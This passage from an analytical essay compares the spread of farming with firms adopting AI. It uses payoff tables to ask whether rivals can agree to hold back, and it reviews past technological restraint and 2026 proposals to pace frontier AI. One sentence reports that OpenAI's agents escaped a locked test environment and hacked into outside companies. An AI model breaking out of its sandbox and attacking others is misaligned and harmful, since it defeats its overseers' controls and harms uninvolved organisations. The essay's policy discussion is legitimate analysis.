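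At any plausible growth advantage, then, firms have been copying AI faster than adopters could have displaced them. If that continues, most non-adopters will adopt it long before anyone drives them out of business, much as foragers at Boncuklu took up farming instead of being replaced by farmers, as happened in Denmark. But these rates cover any use of AI. Nobody has comparable figures for delegation, which could spread more slowly because it requires more trust, or much faster because the firm already has the software. The survey also counts a corner shop and a national chain as one firm each. Weighted by employment, AI use in winter 2025–26 was 32% instead of 18%, so a small number of large adopters can matter more than the table suggests.

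### What firms inherit

Farming spread by replacement at the pace of human births, whereas a firm can grow as fast as it finds money, staff and customers. The nearest equivalent to a farmer's child is a new branch, which starts out with its parent company's suppliers, software and training. These advantages matter in retail, where new branches of existing firms were more productive from the start than shops founded by new firms. The branches also kept improving over the next five years, while the new firms' surviving shops hardly improved.

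Foragers who joined farmers had to change how they lived, but a shareholder in a company that refuses to delegate work to AI can sell the shares and buy a competitor's the same morning. Shareholders may be better off if the company fails slowly than if it spends its last money on catching up. Capital can therefore leave non-adopters more easily than people could leave a forager band, and its withdrawal can put a firm out of business even while its customers are still happy.

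Farming and AI differ most in how skill spreads. Every farmer's child had to learn to farm, but a trained AI system can be in use at ten thousand firms on the day of its release. Han and colleagues add that AI systems can change their behaviour far faster than people do. Early farmers could see a neighbour's crop fail before they planted the same seed, but when a supplier updates an AI system, every firm that has delegated a decision to it may start deciding differently overnight, including firms that compete with one another.

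Quick copying helps late adopters in one respect. If competitors all rent the same system from the same few suppliers, it gives none of them a lasting advantage, and a firm that waits two years can rent a better one. But that firm will have missed two years of learning which decisions the system gets wrong.

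## Whether competitors can agree to hold back

The fourth premise of the compulsion claim is that competitors cannot jointly hold back. That depends largely on what each would gain by breaking an agreement.

### When an agreement needs penalties

Suppose two rival firms are deciding whether to delegate to AI. The table gives one firm's yearly profit under two sets of invented figures. The other firm faces the same choices.

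| This firm | Its rival | Profit in an assurance game | Profit in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Delegates | Holds back | 8 | 12 |
| Holds back | Delegates | 2 | 2 |
| Delegates | Delegates | 5 | 5 |

In an assurance game, each firm delegates only because the other does. If its rival holds back, a firm earns 10 by holding back too and only 8 by delegating, perhaps because the AI system makes expensive mistakes. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 5 by delegating too and only 2 by holding back. Two firms that distrust each other could therefore both delegate and earn 5, even though both would earn 10 by holding back. An agreement to hold back solves this easily, because neither firm gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. With these figures, each firm only has to be more than 60% sure that the other will keep its word.

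In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore delegate and earn 5, although both would earn 10 if they held back. A promise to hold back is not enough, because each firm can earn 2 more by breaking it. A fine of more than 2 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only one in four, the fine would have to be more than 8.

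If a firm breaks the agreement and starts delegating, its rival can also punish it by delegating too. The firm gains 2 in the first year and then loses 5 every year, so it ends up worse off. But retaliation comes too late if a year's head start gives a lasting lead.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used similar games to question whether the builders of powerful AI are in an arms race at all. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, each side loses one unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything both sides have, which turns it into an assurance game. With the same payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and otherwise do what the other side does. Grace stresses that the payoffs, and therefore the thresholds,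 are made up, but people who talk of an AI arms race usually assume it is a prisoner's dilemma without checking.

Most delegation carries no risk of shared disaster. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans mainly risks its own money, so if the system works well, delegating is profitable regardless of what other banks do. Banks may also have no reason to agree to stop. Agreements matter where delegation harms outsiders or leaves all competitors worse off.

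### What foragers could not arrange

Foraging bands across Europe could not have agreed to keep farming out. Farming took about a hundred generations to reach the northwest, so the parties would have included people who never met, shared no language and often had never seen a field. Nobody could have punished a breach 2,000 kilometres away. Each generation would also have had to renew the agreement. Even if each had a 99% chance of renewing it, the agreement would have had only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations.

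Foragers also could not have stopped the spread of farming by agreeing not to farm. Even if every forager in Europe had agreed, farming families would still have had children and cleared the next valley. The farmers would have had to hold back, and they had little reason to.

Foragers could cooperate on a smaller scale. *No True Scotland* mentions settled hunter-gatherers in France who built large walls to trap fish. People who shared a river mouth could see who was working and who was taking too many fish, but nobody could monitor a whole continent that way.

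Modern firms and states have ways to enforce restraint that foragers lacked. Courts can fine a firm that breaks a rule, and stock exchanges already halt everyone's trading algorithms at once. States can sign treaties and send inspectors. Millions of firms also rent their AI systems from a handful of developers, so a rule that binds the developers could limit what all their customers can delegate, although it would not reach firms that run freely downloadable models. Drago adds that very few people can advance the most capable systems, which is why Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars.

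Monitoring may be the weak point of an agreement to hold back. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of its case studies, the research group AI Impacts expects lessons from nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Checking whether a firm has delegated a decision to an AI system would be harder still, because the records would show a manager in charge even if that manager approved everything the system proposed.

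### Technologies that people declined or delayed

People hold back technologies more often than talk of inevitability suggests. Grace lists technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects dozens of delayed or abandoned projects, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Three cases show how much restraint depends on the parties' incentives.

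In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. The next February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The moratorium held without legal penalties. This was probably close to an assurance game, because the scientists shared the fear and lost little by waiting if their rivals waited too. But the pause lasted less than a year, and the scientists never gave up the technology.

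States have much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons. Maas counts some 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provides for inspections, and violators risk sanctions. Many states also had less to gain from a bomb because an ally protected them. But the treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it, or North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

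The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. AI Impacts gives this as the best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thought it could get away with it. The two treaties differed in other ways, but this is the outcome one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can detect a breach.

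The most valuable technology on these lists may be geoengineering, which would cool the planet, such as by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists have discussed it since the 1970s. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and it might cost a thousandth of that each year. No country has deployed it, mainly because scientists and activists opposed even small experiments. This restraint didn't require a treaty, but it was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

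However, everyone would benefit if geoengineering cooled the planet, so no single firm or government stood to collect trillions. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation. A firm that replaces expensive managers with cheap AI keeps the savings, so geoengineering is a poor guide to what that firm would do.

Holding back can also be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that in some countries, obstacles to nuclear power have cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Still, countries can sometimes decline a technology without anyone else's agreement, if they are willing to accept the losses. Italy banned nuclear power while neighbouring France relied on it, and used other sources of energy instead.

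Surveys of technological restraint probably miss some cases and wrongly include others. Maas thinks the lists are too short because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built. But some of the listed cases may not be restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to petrol cars' more masculine image and their appeal for touring, though poor batteries could explain much of it. Maas also includes the Tokugawa firearms ban, which historians of Japan doubt. Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere. Abandoned technologies often had distant and uncertain benefits, were controlled by a single institution, or faced a hostile public. AI earns money at every stage of its development, and many organisations build it.

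### Older societies and tighter competition

Maas would also count premodern evidence. *No True Scotland* finds that none of the usual reasons for excluding premodern societies is sound. The most tempting reason, that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution are relevant, fails because historians disagree about what caused that revolution and most farming states never had one either. Nobody can therefore say with confidence which earlier choices were dead ends.

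Drago describes how the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use carts, even though people could have pushed or pulled them. People who understand the principle behind a useful technology can evidently go a long time without using it.

Competition is tighter now than it was for premodern societies. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because none of their neighbours had any, whereas a modern firm's rivals can rent a new AI system on the day of its release. This is a strong objection to the idea that a firm can safely decline alone, but a weaker one to agreements, because the connections that tighten competition also let rivals negotiate, inspect one another and impose sanctions. Premodern cases therefore make it more plausible that societies can work well without a given technology, but they are little help in judging whether modern rivals can agree to hold back.

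Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think restraint fails whenever a technology has a quick, overwhelming advantage and no good substitute. Drago replies that nobody can test this if the only sign of an overwhelming advantage is that people adopted the technology. Drago also argues that people can create a substitute. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for decades, until governments and investors supported wind and solar power long enough to bring the cost down. In terms of the payoff table, they reduced the temptation to burn coal by raising the profit from holding back, not by fining anyone who burned it.

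Drago wants to do the same with AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. Drago has co-founded a company to build it, so both sides of this dispute have a business at stake. The energy example suggests that such a substitute is possible but may take a long time. Drago also warns that the opportunity may pass, because people who have already lost their jobs to automation cannot pay for tools to compete with it.

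Kulveit objects that Mechanize's argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People may get better at coordinating, perhaps with the help of AI, and Kulveit expects a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who make human labour worthless. The failed bans in Mechanize's essay are much better evidence that governments have often coordinated badly than that they can't improve, though nobody has shown that they will improve in time.

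### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began asking for limits on themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

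A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it soon had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one. Their reason, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the aim and said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

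In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first step is the most useful for any agreement, because evaluators would let rivals check that the others were keeping to it. The second step faces a legal obstacle because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

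The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws supported coordinated pacing, writing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 29 September six developers signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

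At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also slow overall development and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Against this kind of worry, Grace argues that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

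Anthropic also restrained itself a little. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving future ones, which limits what it delegates to its newest AI. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The voluntary wait is very short, at 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate 14 days was. If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of models separate today's systems from some critical level of capability, the voluntary waits would total 12 weeks and the legal ones 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the legal waits might just be enough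 and the voluntary ones are far too short. Both would gain less time than these totals, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down but fears slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not punish even this much restraint. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have hoped that the law would bind Anthropic's competitors.

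Amodei admits that Anthropic's support for regulation has led critics to accuse it of regulatory capture, which is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that it proposed to slow. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead, and audits and evaluators cost a small newcomer proportionally more than a giant. But the waiting period delays the leader most, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change them. They disagree about whether the companies should have so much say in the rules.

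Even when companies ask for rules out of self-interest, the request suggests that they feel pressure from their rivals, since otherwise they could slow down without rules, and that they think the pressure can be changed, since otherwise they would have little reason to ask. But the request doesn't show which game they are in. In both columns of the payoff table, a firm earns 10 if everyone holds back and 5 if nobody does, so its managers would welcome a common limit either way. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but managers would do that whether they meant to keep the limit or break it. Better evidence will be whether the six companies that signed the White House accord keep to it when a rival is about to release a stronger model, since no court will make them.
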